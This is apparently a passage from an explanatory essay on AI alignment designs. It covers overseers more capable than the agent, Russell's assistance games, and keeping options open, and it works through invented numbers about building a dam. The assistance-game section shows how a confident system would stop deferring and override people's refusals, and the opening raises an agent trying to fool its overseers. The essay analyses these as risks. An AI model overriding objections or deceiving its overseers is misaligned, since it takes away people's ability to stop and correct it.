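Much therefore depends on whether the overseer can remain more capable than the agent. Supporters imagine an agent guided by a slower but more capable overseer, such as a team of people with AI assistants that argue for and against each action. The agent could do far more than any one person, but would struggle to fool the team. Critics doubt that such a team could keep up with the best systems trained on results.

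### Assistance games

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have developed designs called assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't start out knowing them. It has to learn them from what the person says and does, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and to let people stop it.

Suppose a good dam would be worth 10 to the town, a bad one −10, and no dam 0. The system can build without asking, or it can ask and build only if the townspeople say yes. With these invented numbers, the expected values are:

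| System's confidence that the dam is good | Build without asking | Ask, if people always answer correctly | Ask, if people are wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

At 60% confidence, the system does better by asking, even if people are often wrong. At 95%, it gains very little by asking even people who never make mistakes, and if they are wrong 30% of the time, it should build the dam without asking. So the system defers because it expects to learn something, and it stops deferring when it is confident that its own judgment is better than theirs. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, but if it were sure of a mistaken model of the townspeople, it would ignore their objections just when they needed to stop it.

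In an assistance game, a system needs to know less in advance about what people want, but it still has to predict how their answers relate to what they want. That requires a model of the errors people make, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. It also needs a realistic estimate of how wrong it could be. Designers could instead require it to obey a refusal however much it expects to gain by overriding it, but then its safety would no longer come from its uncertainty about people's preferences.

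### Keeping options open

A system can also put off the hardest predictions by keeping people safe and letting them choose later, as in Christiano's chain of delegates. People then wouldn't have to think faster to keep up with the AI. CEV's rule of stopping when spread is high has a similar purpose.

The value of waiting depends on what people will learn. Suppose the dam is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the town, and the untouched valley is worth 5. Building now is worth 6 on average. If ten years of study would reveal the dam's value, the town could build if it is 10 and keep the valley if it is 2, which averages 7.5. Waiting is then better if the town would lose less than 1.5 by going ten years without the dam's electricity. If the town would learn nothing, waiting would only mean ten years without the electricity.

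So the system still has to predict how much people would lose by waiting, whether they will know more later, and whether they will still be able to build. It also has to predict which options people will care about, because counting options isn't enough. Flooding the valley removes thousands of places to walk and creates thousands of places to sail, and the system can't learn from the count which ones the town would miss. Health, freedom and accurate information are easy to recognise as important because people need them for almost anything they might later want. Preserving these takes much less knowledge of individuals than choosing between the valley and the reservoir.

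Options are also little use to people if someone else has shaped how they will choose. One suggestion is for people to decide in advance which influences they welcome, such as schools, books and friends, so that the system doesn't have to recognise every form of manipulation. But ordinary social life includes advertising and political campaigns, and people who use AI advisers to win arguments would make it even harder to separate welcome influences from manipulation. Somebody would still have to predict where a welcome influence was likely to lead.

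For some decisions, the system can find an option that people can undo. The town might put a small turbine in the river and remove it after a few summers if people dislike it, so the system would need a forecast only for those summers. But the turbine would produce less power than the dam, and the system would still have to predict whether that would be enough.
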